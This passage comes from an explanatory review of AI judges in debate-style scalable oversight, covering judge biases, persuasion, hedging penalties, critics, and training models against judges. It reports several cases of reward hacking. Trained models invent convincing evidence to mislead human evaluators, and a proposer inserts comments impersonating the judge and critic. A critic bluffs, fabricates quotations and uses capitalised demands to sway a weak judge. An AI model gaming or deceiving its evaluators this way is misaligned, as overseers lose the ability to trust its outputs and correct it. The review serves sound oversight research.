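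$$\alpha = p\left(\frac{1}{\rho} - 1\right), \qquad \beta = (1-p)\left(\frac{1}{\rho} - 1\right)$$

If each juror is right 70% of the time, a majority of five independent jurors would be right 84% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.7, close to what Yang and colleagues measured for the MiniMax models, the formula gives only 71%. The Qwen models' errors had correlations above 0.94, and going from one juror to five raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. Mixing model families didn't make the errors independent either. In Carro and colleagues' study, AI panels also were not significantly more accurate than single AI judges.

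Yang and colleagues got much larger changes by having two judges exchange rebuttals. When they paired Qwen3-1.7B with a stronger model, accuracy rose by about 30 points between the first round and the last. But whenever their software could not read a first-round verdict, it recorded the first answer as the judge's choice, and it did not log these failures. Some of the improvement may have come from the software reading a verdict in a later round rather than from the rebuttals.

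### A plausible explanation is enough

An AI judge often sees an answer together with an argument for it, as in consultancy. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how an explanation affects judges that can check the answer themselves. They gave 14 AI judges images, including medical scans and charts, each with a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was right. Of the 180 answers, 96 were wrong.

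Without an explanation, the judges rejected on average 42.4% of wrong answers and 23.3% of right ones. With an ordinary explanation arguing that the answer was right, they rejected 29.7% of wrong answers and 12.6% of right ones. These two changes nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy fell by less than two points, and accuracy alone would not have shown most of the effect.

Signal detection theory separates a judge's ability to tell right from wrong from its general willingness to accept. If $H$ is the share of right answers the judge accepts, $F$ is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, then

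$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

Explanations made 12 of the 14 judges more lenient, as measured by a lower $c$. They produced no clear average change in $d'$, which is higher when judges are better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Cai and colleagues also wrote explanations using 41 persuasion techniques, including threats and dense information. On average these worked no better than the plain explanations, and the techniques with the most persuasive rhetoric did not mislead judges more. Generic explanations with no specific content made judges slightly stricter, and explanations taken from another question made them much stricter. The judges were therefore responding to what an explanation said, not just to its presence.

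An explanation adds claims as well as words, so the result isn't purely a presentation effect, but the judges could have checked those claims against the image. Even on easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time by themselves, persuasive explanations reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers in the main test when they saw an explanation, although Luna was misled on a separate set of images. The study shows that a lone advocate can mislead an AI judge, but none of the judges heard from a critic, so it doesn't show whether an opponent would prevent this.

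### Better advocates before the same court

AI judges did hear both sides in the experiment reported in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) and described by the Law Society of Ireland. It used 15 cases on which appeal judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models wrote 1,200 arguments, and 20 versions of AI judges decided between opposing ones. Advocates were assigned to sides at random, so each would win about half the time if advocacy made no difference.

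The better advocate in a pair won between 58% and 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate, GPT-5.1, faced the weakest, GPT-4o, it won between 63% and 91% of the time. The six large commercial judges were in the lower part of that range, at 66% to 79%. These cases have no agreed right answer, so the figures don't show how many verdicts were mistakes. A court should respond to a better argument, but it is hard to find out what made these arguments better.

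Suttle and Lillis tried to separate legal substance from argumentative form in two ways. They first gave the advocates a summary of the arguments that lawyers had made in the real case. If GPT-5.1 had been winning by finding points that GPT-4o missed, the summary should have narrowed the gap between them. The overall influence of advocacy fell slightly for 14 of the 20 judges, but the drop was not significant for any of them. When two copies of the same advocate faced each other and only one had the summary, that copy won more often in all eight comparisons, with win rates from 51% to 68%. The extra content therefore had an effect, but only a small one.

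They also compared countries. Language models probably know American law better than Irish law, so if the judges were persuaded by legal content, advocacy should have mattered more in American cases. It usually did, but the differences between countries were significant for only 13 of 40 combinations of judge and condition.

Neither test shows that style explains the rest. GPT-5.1 might have developed the same legal points more rigorously, which would be a difference in substance. Two law graduates who compared the arguments both rated GPT-5.1 highest, but neither rated GPT-4o lowest, whereas the AI judges did. The AI judges may have been reacting to something the graduates did not care about. But the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so they are a weak standard.

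A judge can be hard to sway and still judge poorly. GPT-5-nano, on its lowest reasoning setting, was among the hardest to influence, but swapping the order of the arguments changed 58% of its verdicts. It also reversed its initial decision 82% of the time after reading only an argument for the other side. It probably could not tell which of two arguments was better, so the advocate's skill had little effect. The six large commercial judges were more stable, changing 11% to 18% of verdicts when the order changed and reversing 7% to 19% of decisions after reading one side alone.

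### Punishing an honest hedge

Expressed uncertainty is one of the few features that researchers have tested on both people and AI judges with the same material. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) took answers to factual questions and added phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "very confidently" without changing the answer. The judge also saw a reference answer, so it didn't need to rely on the writer's confidence.

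Most of the five AI judges still marked hedged answers down. When judging correct answers written by GPT-4, hedges lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 92.7% to 73.7% and the small Llama-3-8B's from 95.0% to 47.8%. GPT-4-turbo showed no such penalty in this task. In a separate comparison, Llama-3-70B preferred the stronger of two models 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to the stronger model's answers.

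Hedging barely affected the human judges, whose accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. That result comes from nine people judging 100 questions, and it doesn't mean that people ignore confidence in general. The students in Price and Stone's experiments preferred an overconfident adviser when they had no reference answer to compare with the advice. Unlike those students, the AI judges didn't reward confident phrases, and most slightly preferred answers without them.

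Hedging may also lower scores in job interviews. In examples from *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), two Llama models gave scores of 1 or 2 to sensible answers that began with "I try to". The answers were also short and general, and the models' explanations cited this, so the hedge may not have caused the low scores. All of these judges are now old, and Lukassen and colleagues' tests of 2026 judges did not include hedging. If the penalty persists, it will hurt an honest debater whose correct answer needs a qualification.

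### When a critic helps

None of these experiments shows how well an AI judge does when a critic can point out mistakes. Elasky and colleagues tested this with their form of debate, in which the critic may agree with the proposer. One copy of a strong model proposed a solution, another copy acted as the critic, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The May 2026 preprint covered programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and the June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added mathematics.

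Judges were scored by macro-F1, which averages performance on right and wrong solutions so that a judge can't do well by accepting everything. In one setting, a judge that always agreed with the proposer would have had 60.8% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.378. The table compares judges that saw only the solution, judges that also read the proposer's defense, and judges that read a full debate.

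| Task | Debaters | Judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
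| Math | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Math | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in five of the eight rows, by 2.5 to 10.9 points of accuracy. In the other three, gpt-oss on code and the smallest Qwen judge on both code and math, the differences could be due to chance. The size of the gain also depends on the wording of the judge's instructions. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, a simpler prompt cut the gain in macro-F1 from 14.0 points to 7.3, mainly because consultancy's score rose.

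In mathematics, debate beats consultancy partly because consultancy lowers the judge's score. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 with the solution alone, 0.682 after the proposer defended it, and 0.746 after a debate. Adding a critic made up for the harm of one-sided advocacy, but the judge did no better than with the solution alone. The drop after the proposer's defense agrees with Cai and colleagues' finding that explanations make judges more willing to accept an answer.

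Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says instead of summarizing it as testimony. Suppose a critic says that a program fails when its input is empty. The judge can check this by working through the program with an empty input. A judge who only notes that the critic found a fault has little to go on besides who is speaking and how convincing they sound.

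In the May experiments, both conditions held in the three pairings where debate helped and failed in the other two. In those two, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge at classifying solutions, and the small Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better. In a sample of correct verdicts, the judges who benefited from debate did their own checks in at least 91% of cases. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of cases with consultancy but only 31% with debate, and the small Qwen judge's rate fell from 67% to 53%. Because there were only five pairings and both conditions failed in the same two, the study can't show which condition matters more.

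The June update casts some doubt on how much the checking achieves. In the larger Qwen pairing, where debate helped, the judge's recall (roughly the share of cases it labeled correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics are more often wrong on hard problems, which explains some of this difference. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges were often "just rubber stamping" the critic's verdict, despite instructions to verify it. Rubber stamping works well while the critic is honest and more capable than the judge, but it would give little protection against a critic that had learned to mislead.

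Judges who read only the solution and the critic's first response did about as well as those who read the whole debate. In the pairings where debate had helped in May, judges reached the same verdict in both formats 94% to 99% of the time. One commenter on the June post therefore objected that this was a more elaborate grading system, not adversarial debate, since the critic was free to agree. The commenter also worried that macro-F1 favored debate because it gives higher scores to judges who accept and reject equally often. Elasky and colleagues calculated that this could explain only about one point of the 14-point gain on code, and found that all five gains remained significant on another measure. They accepted that their debates were not adversarial and that they had not tested what happens after training.

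### Which human effects recur

People and AI judges are most alike in how they come to disagree about the same text. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 AI judges compare pairs of answers overall and on 87 separate features, such as clarity and detail. Among the 19 judges without a severe position bias, two judges who preferred different answers still agreed 85.9% of the time on which answer had more of a given feature. Seven people showed the same pattern on 21 selected pairs, agreeing on 92.8% of the features but only 57.6% of the overall choices. Both groups mostly noticed the same differences but weighed them differently. However, AI judges who chose different winners agreed only 64.2% of the time on which answer was more factually accurate, so they disagreed more about substance than the 85.9% average suggests.

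| Feature | People | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Viewers favored the first of two pitches | Strong effect in 2024 judges, slight in the best 2026 ones |
| Extra length | May help, but the evidence is weak | GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, 2026 judges punish it |
| Hedging | Costs credibility when nobody can check | Most 2024 judges penalized it even with the answer in front of them |
| Irrelevant show of learning | Equations and brain science impressed non-experts | Invented citations tend to count against an answer |
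| Famous name | Large effect on reviewers of papers | No bias in 2026 language-model judges, but bias in three of eight typed models |
| One-sided case | A lone adviser often misled people | Explanations misled most judges, and consultancy lowered scores in math |

AI judges also have weaknesses with no close parallel in the human studies. Four versions of Claude changed an earlier decision 55% to 88% of the time when Suttle and Lillis showed them that decision along with an argument for the other side, compared with 11% to 44% when they saw only the new argument. Suttle and Lillis had expected that seeing the decision would make the models stick to it. They attribute the result to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that comes from training models to be helpful. Sycophancy should matter less in a debate, where the judge hears two opposing positions and has no single one to agree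 with.

Researchers can also look inside an AI judge and change its bias. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of three open models as they scored answers with and without cues, such as a note that most reviewers disliked the answer. Activity in the biased cases differed consistently from activity in the normal ones. Adding that difference to the model's activity as it processed an answer without cues reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it in a biased case restored the normal score. Random changes of the same size had about a tenth of the effect. The same internal patterns helped predict when a judge would unfairly mark down an answer on three kinds of test it had not seen before, a prediction nobody can yet make by watching a human reviewer read.

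## What happens when models are trained to win the judge's verdict?

Suppose a judge scores each answer by adding its presentation to its quality, and a developer draws 16 answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest score. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. How much of that advantage is quality depends on how much the two traits vary and whether they go together. Let quality have a standard deviation of 1 and presentation a standard deviation of $s$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between them. The expected gain in quality is then

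$$1.77 \times \frac{1 + \rho s}{\sqrt{1 + s^2 + 2\rho s}}$$

| Spread of presentation, compared with quality | Correlation | Change in quality, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | +1.25 |
| Three times as large | 0 | +0.56 |
| Three times as large | −0.5 | −0.33 |

The judge has the same bias in all three cases: it counts a point of presentation as heavily as a point of quality. If the judge ignored presentation, selection would raise quality by the full 1.77. The bias reduces this gain, but selection still improves the answers in the first two cases, so training with a biased judge isn't always harmful. Quality falls only if $\rho s$ is below −1, which requires that better-presented answers tend to be worse and that presentation varies enough to outweigh quality in the score.

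Both numbers describe the answers a model can produce, which change during training. If the model can't solve a problem, all 16 answers will be wrong and the judge can only pick the one that looks best. Over thousands of rounds, the model may also develop a style that none of its first 16 answers had, which raises $s$. So the same judge can improve a model early in training and make it worse later.

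### Training on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an early test with human evaluators, using models that are now old. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs, with rewards that imitated human judgment. They used a reward model to score the story answers. They scored programs on the two easiest tests of each problem, because people checking programs tended to write a few simple tests. Afterwards, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to check each story answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to check each program.

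| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers people accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers overall, although the models had barely become more accurate. The evaluators put in at least as much effort as before. The trained story model made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied on running their own simple tests, which the faulty programs often passed. Only part of this is a presentation effect, because inventing evidence adds false content to an answer.

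In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll read the code and found a serious problem with the story results. The reward model was never given the story, and the software cut the trained model's copy so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. The trained model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, only to sound correct. When they restored the full text for one of the two story setups, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared.

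They had also switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. When they made only those changes and left the stories cut short, the hacking disappeared but the model learned little. They found that the software had also cut short about a third of the programming prompts, but they did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human study. Scalable oversight aims to supervise systems that know more than the judge, so a realistic test can withhold the full text from the judge but not from the model. Wen and colleagues' experiment is therefore good evidence that people can miss errors in trained answers, but poor evidence of how often ordinary training produces such answers.

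*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment close to the best-of-16 example, run on real people. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked to language models that argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. In some conversations, the model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a reward model picked the one it predicted would change the person's opinion most. With open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale of agreement and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Other methods reduced accuracy more. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower.

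The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. Models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims of any kind, with each extra claim adding about 0.3 points. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The inaccuracy looks like a by-product of making so many claims, perhaps because a model runs out of well-supported ones. This resembles the negative correlation in the worked example, where the judge rewards something that comes with low quality rather than low quality itself. However, nobody challenged the models' claims in these conversations, and the political questions had no correct answers.

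### Training against an AI judge alone

Researchers can check an AI judge's verdicts on school mathematics problems against correct answers the judge never sees. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had small Qwen models write answers, judge them and learn from their own verdicts. The models had to answer without working through the problem, which kept their accuracy low. In the main experiment, training raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's acceptance rate was not inflated.

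The new errors also fooled judges that were not used in training. A panel of three judges from different model families, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, passed 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% after. As with the human panels, adding judges did not remove a weakness they shared.

A simple identity shows when this kind of hacking has room to grow. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy, $F$ the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and $M$ the share of right answers it rejects. Then

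$$\text{acceptance rate} - a = (1-a)F - aM \leq 1 - a$$

When a model's accuracy is 20%, the judge's score can exceed it by as much as 80 points, and in Zhou's experiment the gap reached 74. When a model could work through the problems and got 84% right, the gap was 9 points out of a possible 16. Judge hacking can therefore inflate scores most on questions that a model usually gets wrong, and developers want debate partly for questions where they can't tell how often the model is wrong.

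The quality of the judge matters too. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models in 12 pairings with different judges. The judge accepted more answers after training in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded acceptance, but no pairing gained more than four points of accuracy on new problems. The table shows four of the judges used to train the smaller model. The first column gives the chance that the judge, before training, would score a random right answer above a random wrong one.

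| Judge | Right answer scored above wrong one | Answers accepted, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 89% | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 84% | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 83% | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 76% | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |

Wang measured the depth of hacking as the fraction of a judge's initial rejection rate for wrong answers that was lost by the end. If a judge accepts a share $F_0$ of wrong answers at first and $F$ later, the depth is $(F - F_0)/(1 - F_0)$. Across the 12 pairings, hacking was shallower with better judges, with a rank correlation of −0.69. Size alone is a poor predictor, because judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families ended up anywhere between 0.37 and 0.85.

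The hacked answers used no strange tricks. In one that the strongest judge accepted, the model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Wang also trained both models on true answers, and only the larger one clearly improved. The smaller model's lack of progress may therefore have had little to do with the judge, though that doesn't explain why its accuracy fell so far under the weak judges.

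Having the judge reason before scoring may hide the problem. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that do this with judges that don't. A stronger judge supplied the scores that both kinds learned from, and later evaluated the models trained against them. Models trained against non-reasoning judges soon earned high rewards from those judges but low scores from the stronger judge. Models trained against reasoning judges scored well with the stronger judge too, so a developer with no true answers to check against would have thought the training had succeeded, but the models scored well partly because they had learned to write answers that deceived the stronger judge.

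### Adding a critic at DeepMind

None of these judges saw an objection to the answer. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported training a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class with a critic present. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high school students. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training and could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The trained model's accuracy started slightly below the judge's and soon passed it.

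In the baseline, a proposer, Alice, wrote a solution and received the judge's approval as its reward. In the debate version, a critic, Bob, then wrote a short critique. The judge read both texts, and Alice and Bob split the reward according to the judge's votes. The same network played both roles and learned from both. A third version rewarded Alice for matching the true answer, to show how well training could go with perfect rewards.

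Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for guessing. If the judge accepts a share $H$ of Alice's right answers, a share $F$ of her wrong ones and a share $q$ of all her answers, and $a$ is her accuracy, the coefficient equals

$$(H - F)\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{q(1-q)}}$$

In the baseline, the judge's reliability fell steadily while Alice's reward kept rising. Her accuracy on new problems rose and then fell. With Bob present, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy leveled off instead of falling. Her accuracy peaked at 72.6% in the baseline, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% when the reward was based on true answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and true-answer rewards (2.1 of 4.7 points).

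Two points is a small gain, and the 45% is a rough figure. It pools three baseline runs and four debate runs that had different word limits or instructions, and compares them with a single run on true answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% chance that debate's peak was really higher, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

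The researchers consider the stability more important than the higher peak, because without true answers a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. But some of the stability may have come from slower learning. To keep the two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters, and only half of each batch taught Alice to solve problems. A slower learner should take longer to find the judge's weaknesses. Still, accuracy leveled off by about 40% of the way through training and then held, which is harder to explain by slower learning alone.

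In the baseline, Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. These comments appeared in about 90% of her answers by 30% of the way through training and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. In debate, Alice did not learn to impersonate the judge or Bob, though she still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

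One likely reason training eventually favors hacking is that a trick for impressing the judge, once the model finds it, works on many problems. When Kenton and colleagues based the reward on true answers, rewards were much higher on the training problems than on new ones. The difference was smaller when they based the reward on the judge's verdicts. They suggest that a judge's mistakes are similar from one question to the next, while mathematical skill is more specific to the problem.

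In a preliminary test, the judge picked the better of two solutions from the model, and the model hacked the judge faster than in the baseline. This suggests that the critic's objections helped, not just the chance to compare answers.

### What the critic learned

Bob learned to hack the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem. According to Kenton and colleagues' own commentary, Alice's accuracy then collapsed. The published results come from runs that limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. Even then, Bob used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject Alice's solution because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". He also made useful objections, such as pointing out steps Alice had skipped.

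Instructions to be honest made no difference. Bob learned the same adversarial behavior whether his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions or to argue against Alice, because he received more reward when she lost. The rewards could also override bad instructions. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, she still learned to solve the problems, with or without a critic.

Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning privately and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. Bob then became less honest, routinely inventing quotations from Alice's solution or claiming that she had misread the question. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable and raised Alice's accuracy almost to the level of debate with the normal judge, although her replies also used capitals and accusations. With the normal judge, letting her reply did not help.

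Honest persuasion was harder to learn. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded Bob for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether that meant supporting Alice or opposing her, and he improved only slowly. He could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, since he learned to classify them well when rewarded for that instead. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely or too inconsistently for him to learn how to convince it. This is a problem for the central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because Bob could recognize errors but struggled to convince the judge of them.

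Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics with a weaker AI judge. In Wells and colleagues' work, the critic learned to condemn solutions in harsh, emotive language whether or not they contained a mistake. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first said that a solution looked correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. The weak judge rejected more and more correct solutions. A stronger judge also came to reject more of them, but more slowly.

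Yet the proposer kept getting more accurate, and with the weak judge it did better than a proposer trained without a critic. This is possible because this kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose 80% of attempts are right, and the judge at first accepts 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are then correct 84% of the time. If the critic's bluster lowers those acceptance rates to 30% and 5%, only 43% of verdicts are correct. But the judge still accepts right attempts more often than wrong ones, by 25 percentage points instead of 50, and the proposer can keep learning from that difference. If the critic learned to get right and wrong attempts rejected equally often, the proposer would have nothing to learn from, which may be what happened to Alice when Bob had no word limit.

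Wells and colleagues' curves come from one random seed, and they put more work into the debate prompts than into the lone proposer's. Their model could also solve most of the problems before training, so they had to limit how much it could write. These results show that a proposer can improve while the judge gets worse, but they don't show how often to expect this.

### Does the critic have to be trained?

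Untrained critics can't develop such habits, so a developer might prefer not to train the critic if it helps just as much without training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this in 2026 using best-of-n selection instead of training. For each of 28 difficult questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged every combination. The researchers could then vary how selectively they chose solutions, critiques or replies and measure how often the chosen solution was right.

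With no critic, choosing the solutions the judge liked best raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on visual puzzles but lowered it on programming problems, even though the judge became more favorable. This matches the worked example, where the same bias can be harmless or harmful depending on the answers available. Adding an unselected critic raised accuracy on programming and on formal proofs. Adding a reply raised it further on programming and the puzzles but lowered it on the proofs.

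Having a critic helped, but making it more persuasive by choosing the most effective critiques made almost no further difference on any of the three tasks. The estimates were too noisy to rule out small benefits, and on some programming problems a stronger critic did help, mainly by finding an input that made the program fail.

One example shows how such a critique can win without being sound. The program was supposed to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point in a network. For three points in a row, starting from the middle, the critic said that the right answer was 4 while the program's formula gave 6. The judge believed this specific, confident claim and dropped its support for the program to zero. That verdict was correct because the program was wrong, but the critic's calculation was wrong too. The right answer is 5, since it takes one step to reach either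 end and an average of four more to reach the other. Another critique of the same program, in which the critic admitted finding no counterexample, left the judge 59% in favor.

Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite, that Bob, the critic, has to learn alongside Alice, because an untrained critic did no better than none in their preliminary runs. Both results may be right, since best-of-n selection can only pick from what a model already writes, while Alice's impersonations became common through training. An untrained critic may cope with ordinary mistakes but fail to counter unfamiliar tricks. Arcadia Alignment notes that its method can't detect tricks that work across many questions, because it selects among answers to one question at a time.

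### Slower hacking, or hacking by the critic?

These experiments could mean that debate slows judge hacking, or that it moves the hacking from the proposer to the critic. DeepMind's main results support the first reading, since the judge remained reliable and Alice stopped impersonating it. The runs without a word limit and those of Wells and colleagues support the second. The human findings had suggested that the false side would win more often as training continued. This happened in Wells and colleagues' debates, where the critic was the false side whenever it attacked a correct solution.

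The two readings are compatible because one concerns the proposer and the other the critic. Debate gave the proposer less to gain from impressing the judge, but gave the critic a new reason to try. The critic's success seems to depend on the judge's strength and on what the rules allow. The experiments can't separate these two factors, because DeepMind's setup differed from that of Wells and colleagues in having a word limit, a more capable judge and harder problems. But DeepMind's critic became more aggressive when it was allowed 150 words, and reliability declined with the weakened judge even when a critic was present. It is therefore more accurate to say that debate slows the decline than that it prevents it.

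Kenton and colleagues argue that hacking by Bob, the critic, matters less because users would receive only Alice's first answer. They compare him to a determined defense lawyer, who may mislead as long as the pressure improves Alice's answers. If Bob wins some debates unfairly, Alice has to write solutions that survive even unfair attacks. The researchers are still dissatisfied with his behavior. A limit strict enough to stop him from hacking the judge may also stop him from explaining a subtle mistake, and on tasks without true answers, nobody would see Alice's accuracy collapse.

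Training one network to play both parts also creates a difficulty. Kenton and colleagues want accurate rewards mainly because a model that is rewarded for bad behavior in training may behave badly more generally. In their debates, the network that writes Alice's answers was also rewarded for Bob's bluffs. They kept Bob's critiques away from users but have not yet tested whether what the network learned as Bob affects its honesty elsewhere.

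## Which safeguards could keep a debate judge on the substance?

Hiding which model wrote an argument doesn't hide its style, so developers need other ways to limit style's influence. They can change how the judge scores a debate, what the judge reads and who judges. They can also change the rules so that a debate still works when the judge is sometimes swayed. Researchers have tried few of these remedies in debates, so much of the evidence comes from job interviews, essay marking and AI judges that assess single answers.

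### Scoring fixed criteria separately

A judge who gives one overall verdict can let their liking for the prose raise their opinion of everything else, a bias psychologists call the halo effect. Developers could instead write a list of questions in advance, have the judge answer each one separately, and combine the answers by a fixed rule. The judge might say whether each quotation is genuine, whether the disputed step follows from the one before, and whether the reply met the objection.

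Research on job interviews gives the strongest support for having judges use fixed questions and rating scales. In a structured interview, the employer asks every applicant the same job-related questions and rates the answers on fixed scales. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) estimate an average correlation between interview scores and later job performance of 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. Results vary widely, and in the worst tenth of settings the correlation is 0.18 or lower with structure and about zero or lower without it.

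Structuring an interview also weakens the influence of applicants' self-presentation, but only partly. *The Structured Employment Interview* (Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues, 2014) cites figures from *What You See May Not Be What You Get* (Barrick, Shaffer and DeGrassi, 2009). The correlation between applicants' ratings and their verbal tactics, such as self-promotion and flattery, was 0.27 in loosely structured interviews and 0.17 in highly structured ones. For nonverbal tactics, such as smiling and eye contact, it was 0.40 and 0.30. Some of the remaining correlation is legitimate, since an applicant who describes real achievements gives the interviewer relevant information. But Barrick and colleagues warn that the impression an applicant makes may not carry over to the job.

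Structured interviews differ from ordinary ones in several ways at once, so their benefits can't all be attributed to separate scoring. Levashina and colleagues list 15 components of structure, including note-taking and training, and a typical study uses about six. One comparison does suggest that separate scoring helps. In studies from before 1996, interviewers rated women and racial minorities about 0.20 standard deviations lower, while later studies found almost no gap. Interviewers in the earlier studies more often rated applicants at the end of the interview instead of after each answer. But researchers found this pattern when looking for explanations afterward, and it concerns the effects of applicants' identity, so it is only weak evidence about the effects of style.

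Essay scoring guides, or rubrics, have a worse record. Rezaei and Lovorn (2010), in *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing*, gave each student one of two essays on globalization to mark out of 100. One was well written but barely answered the question. The other answered every part but contained 20 errors of spelling, grammar and structure. Each student marked it first without a rubric and then with one that gave only 10 points to writing mechanics.

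| Graders | Essay | Without rubric | With rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education students | Polished but incomplete | 79.6 | 68.0 |
| Education students | Complete but full of errors | 72.8 | 58.5 |
| Business students | Polished but incomplete | 67.8 | 58.4 |
| Business students | Complete but full of errors | 73.1 | 59.2 |

The rubric made everyone stricter without moving them towards the better answer. The polished essay's lead grew from 6.8 points to 9.5 among education students, while the complete essay's lead shrank from 5.3 points to 0.8 among business students. Rezaei and Lovorn had expected the education students to be harder to sway because those students had studied assessment. The exact gaps mean little, since there were only two essays and different people graded each. But the complete essay lost about 41 points under the rubric, and mechanics and organization together were worth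 only 35. Graders must therefore have taken points off for content or sources too. Evidently, the prose can still affect scores for content and sources when a rubric lists them as separate criteria.

Grant reviewing offers only limited evidence that scoring criteria separately keeps judges on the substance. NIH reviewers score five criteria and give an overall score. Eblen, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes*, analyzed 123,707 applications and found that the score for the proposed approach was the best predictor of the overall score. Panels therefore seem to care most about the research plan. But clear writing could raise the approach score itself, and the study had no comparison group of reviewers who gave only an overall score.

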